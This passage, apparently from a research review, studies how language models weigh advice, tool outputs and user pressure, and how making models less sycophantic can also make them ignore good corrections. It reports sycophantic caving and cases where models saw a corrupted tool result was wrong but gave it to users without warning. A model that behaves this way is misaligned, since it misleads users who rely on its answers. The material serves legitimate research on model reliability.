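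The second prediction concerns the mistakes a model tends to make. The researchers had each model answer every sum 48 times without advice and used half of those attempts to identify its most frequent wrong answer. They then proposed that answer to the model and compared the result with what happened when they proposed other wrong numbers. These were about as far from the correct answer and matched the frequent wrong answer on whether the last digit was right.

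| Model | Accepted its own characteristic error | Accepted matched wrong numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 65% | 6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | 63% to 66% |

All nine models accepted their own characteristic error more often. The smallest difference, six percentage points, was in Qwen3 4B, which accepted nearly every number anyway.

Gemma 4 31B would therefore reject most mistakes from a calculator that fails at random, but accept most mistakes from another model that fails where Gemma does. The result also shows that a model can pass tests that corrupt a tool's output with an arbitrary number and still accept the errors that are most plausible to it.

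### The same wrong answer can help or harm

The third prediction is that the same evidence helps a weak model and harms a strong one. Kawada and Kellis tested this mainly by comparing questions that are hard for a model with questions that are easy for it. They proposed slightly wrong answers, such as 128 for a sum whose answer is 127.

On questions the models almost never answered correctly alone, showing them a wrong number close to the right answer raised their accuracy from 0.4 to 15.6 per cent. It lowered their accuracy to 22.4 per cent on questions they would have answered correctly 76.3 per cent of the time, and to 40.8 per cent on questions they would always have answered correctly. A wrong number can help because showing a model 128, for example, can make nearby numbers more probable as well as 128 itself, and one of those nearby numbers is the right answer.

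In eight of the nine models, near misses began to do harm at a single point, between 16 and 47 per cent unaided accuracy depending on the model. The more accurate a model was on its own, the more reliable a source needed to be before it was worth consulting. On the hardest questions, most models would have gained even from a source that was always slightly wrong, while on the easiest ones the source had to be nearly perfect.

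The best policy is therefore to decide question by question whether to consult a source, but always consulting it may be good enough. If a source is right 80 per cent of the time and its mistakes are near misses, Kawada and Kellis calculate that always consulting it would make a model at most 9.5 percentage points less accurate than the best policy would. Never consulting it would make the model 18 to 35 points less accurate. These figures cover only questions that the model gets right between 10 and 90 per cent of the time, and a source with more convincing errors would reduce accuracy more.

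### Checks that models can do but do not use

A model may be able to show that a proposed answer is wrong even if it cannot find the right one. In the logic puzzle 3-SAT, for example, the model has to set variables to true or false so that every condition in a list is met. One condition might be that x1 is true, or x2 is false, or x5 is true. Checking a proposal takes only one pass through the list, even when finding settings that work would take a long search.

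Kawada and Kellis gave the models proposals that broke at least one of the puzzle's conditions. When asked to solve the puzzle, all twelve models adopted 93 to 100 per cent of these invalid proposals. In separate conversations, the same models checked a sample of 2,287 of the proposals condition by condition. Eleven of the models rejected at least 90 per cent of them, and Llama 3.1 8B rejected 73 per cent. Yet when solving the puzzle, the models adopted 93 to 100 per cent of the proposals they had rejected when checking. Qwen3 32B, for example, rejected every invalid proposal when checking but adopted every one when solving.

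The models gave their verdicts and solved the puzzles in separate conversations, so they could not see their own verdicts while solving. They therefore failed to make a check they could have made, rather than making it and ignoring the result.

The gap also appeared in physics and biology problems. The check was informative enough to analyse in 18 combinations of model and problem type. In these, models adopted between 42 and 99 per cent of the wrong answers they had rejected elsewhere, and the figure was above 80 per cent in 13 of the 18. A better measure of whether the check matters is how much less often a model adopts wrong answers it has rejected than wrong answers in general. This difference was less than one percentage point in 34 of 42 combinations.

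There were some exceptions:

- Checking made a measurable difference when models had to write out the matching strand for a DNA sequence. A model can check this answer letter by letter, which made it the cheapest check among the science problems.
- On arithmetic, the two Gemma models and Qwen3 14B gave the clearest signs of using the last digit as a check. They were less likely to accept a number with the wrong last digit than an equally plausible number with the right one. The Llama models showed almost no such difference.
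- On circuit and gene-reading problems, Gemma 4 31B adopted 93 per cent of wrong answers when it had to reply at once. When it could write out its working, it adopted 45 per cent in the third of replies with the least working and 21 per cent in the third with the most.

The last comparison doesn't prove that each extra line of working helped, because Gemma chose how much to write and may have written more on problems where it could find the mistake. But the researchers chose whether to allow any working, so the large drop from 93 per cent is good evidence that allowing it helped this model.

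### What happens inside the network

To find out why a check may have no effect, Kawada and Kellis altered the internal activity of some models as the models answered. They first tested whether a model copies any number it sees. When the prompt gave the same number as the answer to an unrelated problem, Llama 3.1 8B accepted it 33 per cent of the time, compared with 86 per cent when the prompt proposed it for the current problem. The model was therefore responding mainly to the number being proposed as the answer.

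A network processes text in a series of layers, and the researchers could replace its activity at any layer with activity from a run with a different number. In the earlier layers, the final answer depended on the activity at the proposed number's place in the prompt. From about four fifths of the way through, it depended on the activity at the place where the model was about to write its answer. Blocking the connections that carry the number forward removed 39 to 71 per cent of the number's influence in the five models where that influence was large enough to measure.

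They then found a pattern of activity in Llama 3.1 8B and the small Gemma model that distinguished numbers with the right last digit from numbers with the wrong one. The pattern was slightly clearer in Llama. Strengthening it in Gemma raised the model's acceptance of proposed wrong numbers from 37 to 53 per cent, while a random change of the same size had almost no effect. Strengthening it in Llama changed nothing. Llama's network therefore contained information about the last digit that did not affect its answer.

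A model's judgment of whether a number is right can also depend on the answer it has just given. Llama adopted the proposed wrong number on 28 of 60 sums, but on none when the researchers replaced its internal activity with activity from runs in which it had not adopted the number. When asked for a verdict before answering, Llama called the proposed number correct on 58 of the 60 sums, both with and without the replacement. When asked after answering, it called the number correct on 29 sums without the replacement and on none with it. Because the later verdict followed the answer, a developer who asks a model to review an answer it has just given may learn little about whether the answer is right.

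These experiments are stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the activity and observed the result. But the most detailed ones used only one or two models with about eight billion parameters, and some covered only 60 sums.

### How much the short answers explain

In the standard arithmetic prompt, the researchers told the models to reply with only "Answer:" and a number, and they switched off the models' reasoning modes. They set a similar rule for solving logic puzzles. For checking a puzzle, they told the models to go through every condition and allowed up to 4,096 tokens. Checking and solving therefore differed in how much the models could write and in whether the researchers had asked them to check.

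This probably explains much of the result on the logic puzzles. When the researchers asked for a one-word verdict instead, ten of the twelve models did no better than chance at telling valid proposals from invalid ones. If a model has to answer at once, and can neither solve the puzzle nor check the proposal in that time, repeating the proposal may be its best option. Ministral 3B solved only 2.6 per cent of the puzzles alone, so even a fairly unreliable source would be right more often than it was. In Lee's experiments, longer replies let models correct many more of their errors, which also suggests that stopping models from writing out their working hides some of what they can do.

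The length limit is a weaker explanation for the science problems. Some of those prompts let the model work through the problem before answering, but ten of the twelve models typically used no more than 33 of the 4,096 available tokens, so they seldom used the room they had to check. The prompts did not ask for a check, however, and the models might have checked more often if directly told to.

A model can adopt a wrong tool result even when its reasoning mentions a conflict. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) describes tests in which models used search and code-execution tools that returned corrupted results. Nearly every model ran the code tool more often after a corrupted result than after a correct one, which suggests that the models detected a problem. Full reasoning was available for two Qwen models. In the runs where they adopted a corrupted result from the code tool,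 their reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88 to 96 per cent of cases and the correct value in 64 to 73 per cent. Yet across both tools and all the models, only 4.2 per cent of the final answers that adopted a corrupted result warned the user about it.

These percentages exclude runs in which a model rejected the corrupted result, so they do not measure how often reasoning prevented a mistake. They show that a model can have the right value in its written reasoning and still give the user the wrong one, and in those runs more room to write would not have been enough.

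## How models revise numbers and forecasts after advice

Researchers mostly test language models on questions with right and wrong answers, while psychologists mostly ask people for numbers. Even Bajaj and Tiganj, who drew on judge-advisor research, gave models yes-or-no questions. In a direct comparison, a model would give its own estimate, see someone else's and then give a final one. Three studies come close, but none reports a weight of advice.

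Other designs leave out the model's first estimate. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) gave models news reports and prices from prediction markets, where people bet on future events, and recorded one forecast. The forecasting system in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) can take the crowd's estimate as its starting point. Feng and colleagues had GPT-4 combine two other parties' predictions. These designs can show whether a number is useful to a model, but not how far it moved the model from its own view.

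### Seeing the crowd's forecast

The oldest of the three studies dates from late 2023. In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 and Claude 2 forecast 31 yes-or-no questions from a tournament on the website Metaculus, such as whether Bitcoin would reach $40,000 before 2024. Each model gave a range of probabilities, and the researchers used the midpoint as its forecast. They then told the model the human participants' median forecast and asked it to revise its own if appropriate, warning it against both ignoring the crowd and relying on it too much.

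The table shows average Brier scores. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. Always answering 50 per cent scores 0.25.

| Model | First forecast | Revised forecast | Average of first forecast and crowd median |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Claude 2 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

Both models improved, but averaging the two forecasts would have worked slightly better. The difference was statistically significant for both models, though the test treated each model's 93 forecasts as independent when they covered only 31 questions.

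The size of a revision correlated strongly with the initial gap between the model's forecast and the crowd's (0.88 for GPT-4 and 0.87 for Claude 2). This doesn't show what share of the gap the models closed, because the correlation would be perfect whether a model always moved a tenth of the way or nine tenths.

The Brier scores allow a rough estimate of the share. If a model always moves the same share w of the way to the crowd, its revised score is

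(1 − w)²F + w²H + 2w(1 − w)C

where F is the score of its first forecasts, H is the crowd's score and C is the average product of their errors. Averaging is the case where w is 0.5, so its score gives C for any assumed value of H. If the crowd scored 0.12, w is about 0.33 for GPT-4 and 0.41 for Claude 2. Rounding in the published scores makes this imprecise, and GPT-4's weight could be anywhere from 0.2 to almost 0.5. The calculation also assumes that the models moved less than halfway. If the crowd was less accurate than the revised forecasts, a model that moved much further could have earned the same score.

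On that assumption, the weights are close to the human average of 0.39, and a weight of 0.5 would have done better. Models may often need to give advice even more weight than that. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) compared individual models with a prediction market on the date each model's training data ended, and the models' Brier scores were 1.61 to 2.64 times the market's. If those scores measured independent errors, the best weight on the market would be between 0.62 and 0.73.

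The wording of the prompt probably matters too. In *Forecasting Future Language* (2026), models forecast better when told to treat the market's probability as a prior to evaluate and update than when the prompt just listed it with the other information. The weight a model gives to advice, measured with one prompt, may therefore not apply to another.

Schoenegger and colleagues also found that models became more certain when the crowd agreed with them. When the crowd's figure fell inside GPT-4's range, the range narrowed from an average of 17.8 percentage points to 14.2. People also become more certain when advice is close to their own estimate.

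### Revising after news

In *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025) compared how models and human forecasters revise forecasts after reading news, rather than advice. They used 1,613 pairs of Metaculus questions and news items to test six open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Each model rated the chance of the event from 1 to 10, once without the news and once with it. The two ratings came from separate prompts, so the model could not see its earlier one.

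The models' ratings changed in the same way as the human forecast (up, down or no change) in only 22 to 35 per cent of cases. Picking one of the three at random would match a third of the time. The models did better when asked directly which way the forecast should move, and the best one matched the human forecasters in 49 per cent of cases.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that the models usually get the direction right but revise by much too little. Their figures for direction are too low to support the first claim, and their method makes the second hard to judge. A model whose estimate shifted by three percentage points could only keep its rating or move it by a whole step of about ten, while even the smallest human revision counted as a movement. The researchers also converted the crowd's probabilities with a formula that turns certainty into 0.73, so the sizes of human and model revisions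 are not on the same scale.

In one variant, the prompt included the human forecast for the date in question. This brought no measurable gain. Agreement on direction was 31 per cent for the two larger reasoning models, compared with 35 and 34 per cent without the forecast. Models this small may be poor at using such a number.

By contrast, in *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026), models simulating the participants in a human experiment changed their beliefs more than the people had after seeing other people's opinions. But how a model thinks somebody else would respond may differ from how it would revise its own estimate.

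### When other models' estimates help

In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, Schneider and Schramm (2025) gave 202 resolved Metaculus questions to groups of three models. Each model made a forecast, read all three forecasts with the reasoning behind them, and forecast again. Some groups contained GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and others contained three copies of one of them. The researchers scored each group's median forecast by log loss, which heavily penalizes confident mistakes.

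| Group | Background information | Log loss before | Log loss after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three different models | Same for all | 0.501 | 0.481 |
| Three different models | Different for each | 0.475 | 0.453 |
| Three copies of one model | Same for all | 0.525 | 0.545 |
| Three copies of one model | Different for each | 0.517 | 0.525 |

Only the change in the first row was statistically significant (p = 0.017), and it would narrowly miss the usual threshold after correcting for four tests. Still, the pattern makes sense, because copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes. The copies also had a second attempt and did not improve, which suggests the gain in mixed groups came from the other models' views. Schneider and Schramm had expected more benefit where each model held different facts, but the extra facts did not improve even the first forecasts.

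A condition in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas, 2026) most closely matches the human experiments. Three small models, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, estimated the number of plastic disks in photographs of a jar. Each then received the other two models' estimates, without reasons, and estimated again. Their estimates became more accurate.

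In the main condition, the models instead exchanged messages averaging seven words until they agreed on a number, and then each gave a private final estimate. The typical error of a single model fell from a factor of about 3.0 to 2.5, while averaging the three first estimates would have reduced it only to about 2.8. These models did better than simple averaging, unlike GPT-4 and Claude 2 in the earlier study. Groups of copies again gained nothing. The study used only 14 photographs, so the results may depend on how these models misjudge a few jars.

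Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues also had the models rate 100 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. After discussion, the final ratings exactly matched the agreed value for 82 papers. Each model had already agreed to that value, so the match may not show wholesale adoption of advice. In a test on 44 predictions about the 2026 football World Cup, the agreed forecasts were again more accurate than the average of the independent ones, but the models gave no private forecasts afterwards.

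### Weighing two noisy signals

Unlike these studies, *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) varied how precise the advice was, using a method from research on human perception. The researchers gave six models an image of a marker on a ruler and asked for the marker's position. A sentence in the prompt also gave the position, as an exact value or a range. They used six levels of blur on the marker and six widths of range, and made the image and the text disagree slightly. If the image shows 0.50, the middle of the stated range is 0.60 and the model answers 0.58, the weight on the image is 0.2.

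To find the right weight, Xie and Alanwar measured how accurately each model read the image alone. All six models increased the image's weight when they should have, but not by enough. An ideal observer's weight, plotted against the ideal weight, would have a slope of 1. The slope was 0.82 for Qwen3-VL-32B, 0.69 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and between 0.11 and 0.43 for the other four. With a slope of 0.43, a model raises the weight by only 0.17 when it should raise it by 0.40.

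Models often switched between the two sources from trial to trial, which the average weights don't show. Between 39 and 78 per cent of answers copied the middle of the stated range exactly. An average weight of 0.3 on the image often meant that a model took its answer from the sentence on most trials and from the image on the rest. People's average weight of advice reflects a similar mixture.

If we treat the models' reading of the image as their own estimate and the sentence as advice, the models mostly gave the advice too much weight, whereas people tend to give advice too little. The average weight on the sentence ranged from 0.51 to 0.99 across models, while the ideal weight ranged from 0.46 to 0.85. But the models never committed to a reading of the image before seeing the sentence, so they had no first answer to stick to.

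### Numbers that should not count

A number that carries no information can also shift a model's judgement. Companies use language models to grade text, and the prompt may still contain a grade from an earlier round. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models grade 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt called the text a revision and gave a random "prior score" below 4. Seven of the eight models gave lower grades on average with this note than without it, by 0.03 to 0.71 points.

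For one text summary, the results permit a weight. GPT-4.1 gave it an average of 4.245 without the note and 3.817 with it, and the prior scores averaged 2.475:

(3.817 − 4.245) / (2.475 − 4.245) = 0.24

GPT-4.1's grade rose by 0.27 for each extra point of prior score, which gives a second estimate of the same weight. The right weight is 0 if the scores are known to be random. GPT-4.1 had not been told this, and a real low grade for an earlier draft might be weak evidence about the new one, so some movement was defensible.

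The ratio can also be misleading. When the prompt told GPT-4.1 to disregard earlier scores, the same formula gave 0.23, even though the model's grade no longer depended on whether the prior score was 1.0 or 3.9. The note as a whole still lowered the grade, perhaps because it described the text as a revision that had scored badly. On a piece of creative writing, the size of the prior score made almost no difference even without that instruction. Researchers who want to know whether a number acts as advice should therefore vary the number, not just add or remove it.

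### Setting the weights beside the human average

Two further studies report weights that are not comparable, because they measure something else. *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave each agent a private numerical signal and let the agents exchange estimates. The median weight on other agents was 0.25, but the prompt had told each agent to stay anchored to its own signal. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) paired Llama 3.3 70B agents in a game where both players chose a level of risk on a nine-step scale. The fitted weight on the partner describes how much a player cared about the partner's outcome, not how accurate the player thought the partner was. It was 0.21 for the agents and 0.34 for people, and 42 per cent of the agents had a weight of zero or less.

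For comparison with models, *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) reports that people revising numerical forecasts gave a weight of 0.44 to a human expert's advice and 0.41 to a personal AI's.

| Who revised | What they saw | Weight | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, pooled from 129 datasets | Advice of many kinds | 0.39 | Varies widely between experiments |
| People, in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* | A human expert's forecast | 0.44 | Leaves out advice close to the first forecast |
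| GPT-4 | The human median forecast | About 0.33 | Inferred from rounded accuracy scores |
| Claude 2 | The human median forecast | About 0.41 | Inferred from rounded accuracy scores |
| Agents of Liu and colleagues | Other agents' estimates | 0.25 | Prompt told them to anchor on their own signal |
| GPT-4.1 | A random earlier score | 0.24 | One text, and no first estimate of its own in view |

These numbers are similar partly by coincidence, because the right weight differs from row to row. Only the GPT-4 and Claude 2 results test whether models underweight numerical advice as people do. They suggest that both models did, but these models are three years old, and the advice came from a crowd, which deserved more weight than a single advisor would.

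This seems to conflict with Kumaran and colleagues' finding that models give too much weight to opposing advice on two-option questions. Part of the difference may come from the prompt, which included a warning to GPT-4 and Claude 2 against relying too much on the crowd. A model can also move a forecast partway toward the advice, but when choosing between two latitudes it can only keep its answer or switch.

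The answers that copied the sentence about the ruler are the clearest parallel in models to the human split between ignoring advice and adopting it. Those models had no first estimate, so the copying shows that they often choose between two sources instead of combining them, but it doesn't show whether they favour their own view or an advisor's. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues' jar experiment recorded each model's first estimate, the two numbers it saw and its final estimate. Researchers could use these existing data to test for both patterns in current models, by fitting a weight to the estimates and counting how many ignored or copied the advice.

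## Why making a model less sycophantic can make it ignore good corrections

A model that gives up right answers too easily can do so less often by getting better at telling good corrections from bad ones, or just by becoming less willing to change its answer at all.

Suppose a model abandons 40 per cent of its right answers under pressure and corrects 80 per cent of its wrong ones when it sees evidence. Its odds of changing an answer are 2 to 3 under pressure and 4 to 1 with evidence, so the odds are six times as high with evidence. If training divides both odds by four, the model abandons only 14 per cent of its right answers, which looks like a success, but it also corrects only 50 per cent of its wrong ones. The odds are still six times as high with evidence, so the model has become more stubborn but no better at distinguishing evidence from pressure.

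### Comparing models, then changing one

Shapira and colleagues measured how often models adopted an answer endorsed by the user, and how often they adopted one endorsed by a source the prompt described as trustworthy, such as an expert, a textbook or a tool. For half of the questions, the model's first answer had been wrong and the suggested answer was right.

Claude Opus 5 seems far less sycophantic than Claude Sonnet 5, adopting the user's suggestion in 21 per cent of cases against Sonnet's 78 per cent. It also adopted only 27 per cent of suggestions from trustworthy sources, while Sonnet adopted 98 per cent. These figures appear to be averages over right and wrong suggestions. If so, Opus accepted at most 54 per cent of the right answers from trustworthy sources, even if it rejected every wrong one, and Sonnet accepted at least 96 per cent of the wrong ones. The odds that Sonnet adopted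 a suggestion were about 14 times as high when it came from a trustworthy source as when it came from the user. For Opus, they were only 1.4 times as high.

Opus may have been surer of its first answers, so the comparison doesn't prove that resisting users made it stubborn. To control for this, Shapira and colleagues also compared each model with itself under different instructions, which keeps its knowledge the same and should keep its confidence similar.

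The researchers used two system prompts. The milder one told the model to avoid being overly agreeable and to consider whether a user's claim was correct before agreeing. The firmer one told it to treat the user's claims as hypotheses and not to change its answer merely because the user pushed back. Neither prompt mentioned experts, textbooks or tools. Yet when a prompt made a model adopt fewer of the user's suggestions, the model also adopted fewer from trustworthy sources. The two drops had a correlation of 0.87 in the four frontier models. The correlation was 0.90 in two small open models, where the researchers also tried altering the models' internal activity directly.

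This is better evidence of a trade-off than the gap between Opus and Sonnet, but a high correlation shows only that the two drops grew together, not that they were equally large. With only eight data points, from two prompts and four models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to nearly 1. And in most of these tests the user reported what the professor or textbook said, so a model told to doubt the user had some reason to doubt the report too.

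The prompts may also have changed more than how the models respond to suggestions. With the milder prompt, Llama 3.1 8B yielded to users' unsupported suggestions on 22 per cent of science and common-sense questions, down from 57 per cent. But its score on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions with no suggested answers, also fell, from 62 to 37 per cent.

### Training models to resist, to accept evidence, or both

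Ma and colleagues trained models instead of prompting them. They used four open models with three to eight billion parameters and four sets of questions: TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), PopQA (facts about little-known people and works), EX-FEVER (claims to judge true or false) and AQuA (algebra problems).

Their main method was direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of replies to make the preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one. In resistance training, the preferred reply kept a right answer under pressure. In evidence training, it adopted the right answer after a supporting note. A third version used both sets of pairs. The researchers then measured each model's correction rate on new questions twice, once with the evidence presented as a reference note and once with the same text introduced by "I think".

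The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B. In each cell, the first number is the change in the cave rate and the second is the change in the correction rate with a reference note, both in percentage points. A good result is a negative number followed by a positive one.

| Questions | Resistance training | Evidence training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | −26.6 / +0.1 | +20.7 / +7.8 | −20.8 / +11.9 |
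| PopQA | −41.9 / +9.6 | −26.4 / +11.5 | −46.9 / +13.5 |
| EX-FEVER | −32.9 / −53.7 | +4.2 / −12.5 | −26.4 / +0.9 |
| AQuA | −25.9 / −18.3 | +11.7 / +15.0 | +11.1 / +7.3 |

The worst trade-off was on EX-FEVER, where resistance training cut caving by 32.9 points but cut correction by 53.7 points with a reference note and 48.9 with the user's version. Some of the lost corrections may not have reflected useful updating. On similar questions before training, the model abandoned 91 per cent of its right answers under pressure and corrected 80 per cent of its wrong ones with evidence, so it usually reversed itself whatever the message contained. On a true-or-false question, any reversal of a wrong answer counts as a correction, even if the model ignored the evidence.

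PopQA questions have so many possible answers that a model can hardly ever correct its answer by luck. On PopQA, resistance training cut caving by 41.9 points, and the model also made more use of evidence. Assuming its rates before training were the same on the test questions as on similar questions, its odds of changing an answer were 1.4 times as high with evidence as under pressure before training, and about 15 times as high afterwards. On EX-FEVER, the same ratio fell from 0.4 to 0.3. Resistance training therefore made the same model much more selective on PopQA and slightly less selective on EX-FEVER.

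Training on both sets of pairs did better on EX-FEVER, where it cut caving by 26.4 points and slightly raised correction. After this combined training, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B each still had a trade-off on one of the four datasets, Llama 3.2 3B on two and Qwen3 8B on three. These counts are a poor guide to severity, because Ma and colleagues count a trade-off whenever one measure improves and another gets worse, however slightly. In Gemma's trade-off, correction with a reference note fell by half a point while caving fell by 15.4 points. Llama 3.1's was an 11.1-point rise in caving on AQuA.

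Training did not always work as intended. Resistance training made Qwen3 8B abandon right answers more often on all four datasets, by 4.5 to 17.4 points. On TruthfulQA, it became 12.6 points more likely both to cave and, after a reference note, to correct itself, so training seems to have made it more willing to change its answer for any reason. Qwen3 had caved the least before training, 17 per cent of the time on average, so it had less room to improve. Evidence training failed to raise either correction rate on one dataset for each of Llama 3.2, Gemma and Qwen3.

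The training method also mattered. When the researchers trained Qwen3 to imitate the preferred replies without showing it the rejected ones, resistance training reduced caving on three of the four datasets. But combined training by imitation still left trade-offs in six of the sixteen pairings of model and dataset, compared with seven for preference training.

### Removing the weights behind sycophancy

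If the same mechanism makes a model sycophantic and makes it accept good corrections, damaging that mechanism should weaken both behaviours. Shapira and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B by setting 1,000 of each model's several billion weights to zero.

They chose the weights using 512 conversations in which the model had yielded to a user's unsupported suggestion or doubt. For each weight w, they estimated how much less likely the yielding reply would become without it:

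estimated effect of removing w = −w × (rate at which the loss changes with w)

The loss is the negative logarithm of the reply's probability, so a large positive score means that a weight supports yielding. The researchers kept the weights that mattered most for ordinary questions and instructions, and removed the 1,000 weights with the highest scores among the rest. None of the 512 conversations contained a claim from an outside source.

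Removing these weights cut the rate at which Llama yielded on new questions from 57 to 38 per cent, and Qwen's rate from 51 to 29 per cent. Removing 1,000 randomly chosen weights of similar size and location changed almost nothing. No score on the researchers' tests of general ability fell by more than four points, and the models could still learn the meaning of made-up labels from examples in the prompt.

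But removing the weights also made both models respond less to reliable sources that were right. When a source gave the correct answer to a question Llama had got wrong, the log-odds of that answer rose by 2.86 on average, compared with 6.14 before the weights were removed. This 53 per cent fall was larger than the 35 per cent fall in Llama's movement towards wrong answers from users. In Qwen, the useful response fell less than the sycophantic one, by 25 per cent for right answers from sources and 42 per cent for wrong answers from users.

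The researchers then repeated the selection using only conversations in which the model followed a reliable source. In Llama, 39 per cent of the selected weights were the same as before, and in Qwen 30 per cent. When they repeated the original selection with different sycophantic conversations, the overlap was 85 per cent in Llama and 70 per cent in Qwen. A selection based on recalling facts, with no suggested answers, shared only about 1 per cent of its weights with the original.

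The effect did not reliably extend to flattery. For example, Llama gave overly positive feedback on mathematical work slightly more often after the change. Getting a model to criticise poems honestly may require a different remedy from getting it to resist false claims.

### What overlap can and cannot prove

Ma and colleagues found overlap in larger parts of the network. They looked at neurons in the layers that transform each token's information, and at attention heads, which carry information between tokens. They estimated how much each part's response to pressure or evidence shifted the balance between the right answer and a wrong one. On TruthfulQA, between 32 and 45 of the 50 neurons with the most effect under pressure were also among the 50 with the most effect after evidence, depending on the model. Across all four datasets, the overlap ranged from 38 to 90 per cent, compared with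 less than 0.03 per cent expected by chance.

These parts influence the answers. When the researchers copied the activity of the 5,000 most important parts from a run with a second message into a run without one, they reproduced 63 to 85 per cent of the message's effect on PopQA answers. Together with the weight-removal experiment, this is good evidence that changing these parts will affect both caving and correction.

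The overlap between sycophancy and accepting good corrections is weaker evidence that the model cannot separate them. To change its answer for any reason, a model has to read a message, identify the answer it supports and produce that answer instead. Two behaviours that both involve these steps will share parts of the model, even if a different part determines whether it believes the message. This explanation fits the finding by Ma and colleagues that, in three of the four models, the neurons they identified were concentrated most heavily in the final layer, where the network prepares its output. The fact-recall comparison by Shapira and colleagues can't rule it out, because those questions didn't suggest an answer. A better comparison would mention one of the options without endorsing it. Also, more than half of the weights that Shapira and colleagues selected for each behaviour were not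 shared.

When a message shifts a network's internal activity, researchers can describe the average shift as a direction. They can compare two directions with a measure called the cosine, which is 1 when the directions are the same and 0 when they are unrelated. Ma and colleagues found average cosines of 0.40 to 0.84 between the shift caused by pressure and the shift caused by evidence. They measured both shifts against conversations with no second message, so part of the similarity could come from receiving any second message at all.

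Lee had a related problem with a different pair of directions, whose cosine of 0.785 seemed to show that caving and correction were linked. Randomly shuffling the labels also gave cosines between 0.6 and 0.9, so Lee withdrew the result and designed another test.

### When the model can finish its reasoning

For the new test, Lee recorded a model's internal state just after the user asked "Are you sure?" and before the model replied. Using questions the model had first got wrong, Lee trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from this state whether the model would keep its answer or correct it. Lee then applied the probe to questions the model had got right. If a single tendency to change answers leads the model both to correct wrong answers and to abandon right ones, the probe should also predict which right answers it will abandon.

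Its score is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen abandoned answer above a randomly chosen kept one, so guessing scores 0.5. Lee tried several layers of each model.

| Model | Score with short replies | Score with replies of up to 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.59 to 0.67 | 0.41 to 0.49 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.58 to 0.69 | 0.44 to 0.60 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.57 to 0.68 | 0.53 to 0.58 |

The probe also improved on predictions from the model's confidence alone when replies were short, but never when they were long. Lee recorded the internal state before the reply began, so it was the same either way, and the difference must come from what the model wrote. This fits the earlier finding that longer replies mainly raise the correction rate and change the cave rate much less.

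Lee concludes that the conflict between resisting pressure and accepting correction comes partly from testing models that cannot finish reasoning. Alternatively, a shared tendency may still exist but develop during the reply, where this probe could not detect it, or reasoning may make every outcome harder to predict in advance. The last explanation seems less likely for Qwen3 4B, because a probe trained directly on its right answers still improved the prediction of caving with long replies, from 0.80 to 0.84.

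The trade-offs in the other studies might shrink if the models could work through a correction before deciding. Shapira and colleagues told their models to return only the letter of an option, and Ma and colleagues did not vary how much their models could write. Nobody has yet repeated the prompting or training experiments with both short and full replies.

### Steering a model while it answers

Researchers can also steer a model, which means adding a direction to its internal activity as it answers, without changing its weights. Lee used the average difference between the model's state when it was about to keep a right answer and its state when it was about to abandon one. Adding this direction at one layer of Qwen3 4B made the model almost stop changing its answers. Caving fell from 6.1 per cent to zero, but correction also fell from 13.8 to 1.5 per cent, so accuracy did not change.

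Lee then tried applying the direction only when a classifier predicted that the first answer was right. This raised accuracy by at most 0.4 points in Qwen3 4B and 1.0 in Qwen3 8B. With perfect knowledge of which answers were right, the same method would have raised it by 6.9 and 1.5 points. In the smaller model, the method missed most of the possible gain because the classifier wasn't accurate enough at detecting wrong answers.

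These tests provide little evidence about models that reason at length. Lee ran most of them with the model answering immediately to save computing time, and caving and correction were most closely linked in that condition. When OLMo-2 gave replies of up to 256 tokens, steering it had no more effect than adding a random direction.

Ma and colleagues tried to separate the two behaviours by removing from each direction the part it shared with the other. They called a setting selective if caving did not rise and correction improved with both versions of the evidence. This raised the number of selective settings from 5 to 10 out of 36, although for Llama 3.1 the number fell from 2 to 1.

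Their best single result came from Gemma without this adjustment. Caving fell by 10.3 points, and correction rose by 6.2 points with a reference note and 9.9 with the user's version. Some of the gain is probably luck, because the researchers picked the best of 18 settings for each model and the test had only 120 questions. These changes amount to about four, five and eight answers, respectively.

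### Larger models and developers' own reports

The training, weight-removal and steering experiments all used models with at most eight billion parameters. For current frontier models, the evidence of a trade-off comes from experiments with prompts and one-letter answers. A larger model may be better at judging whether a correction is sound, and training could then reward that judgement instead of a general reluctance to change. But size alone evidently does not produce the right balance. Shapira and colleagues tested two large, capable models, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, and found that one resisted most suggestions while the other accepted nearly everything from a trustworthy source.

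The task may matter as much as the size. The gains on PopQA came from questions whose evidence was a short passage about the person or work, so the model mostly had to read it. On AQuA, it had to follow a worked solution, and resistance training reduced correction in the same model by 18.3 points. A developer who tested only factual lookups could miss that loss.

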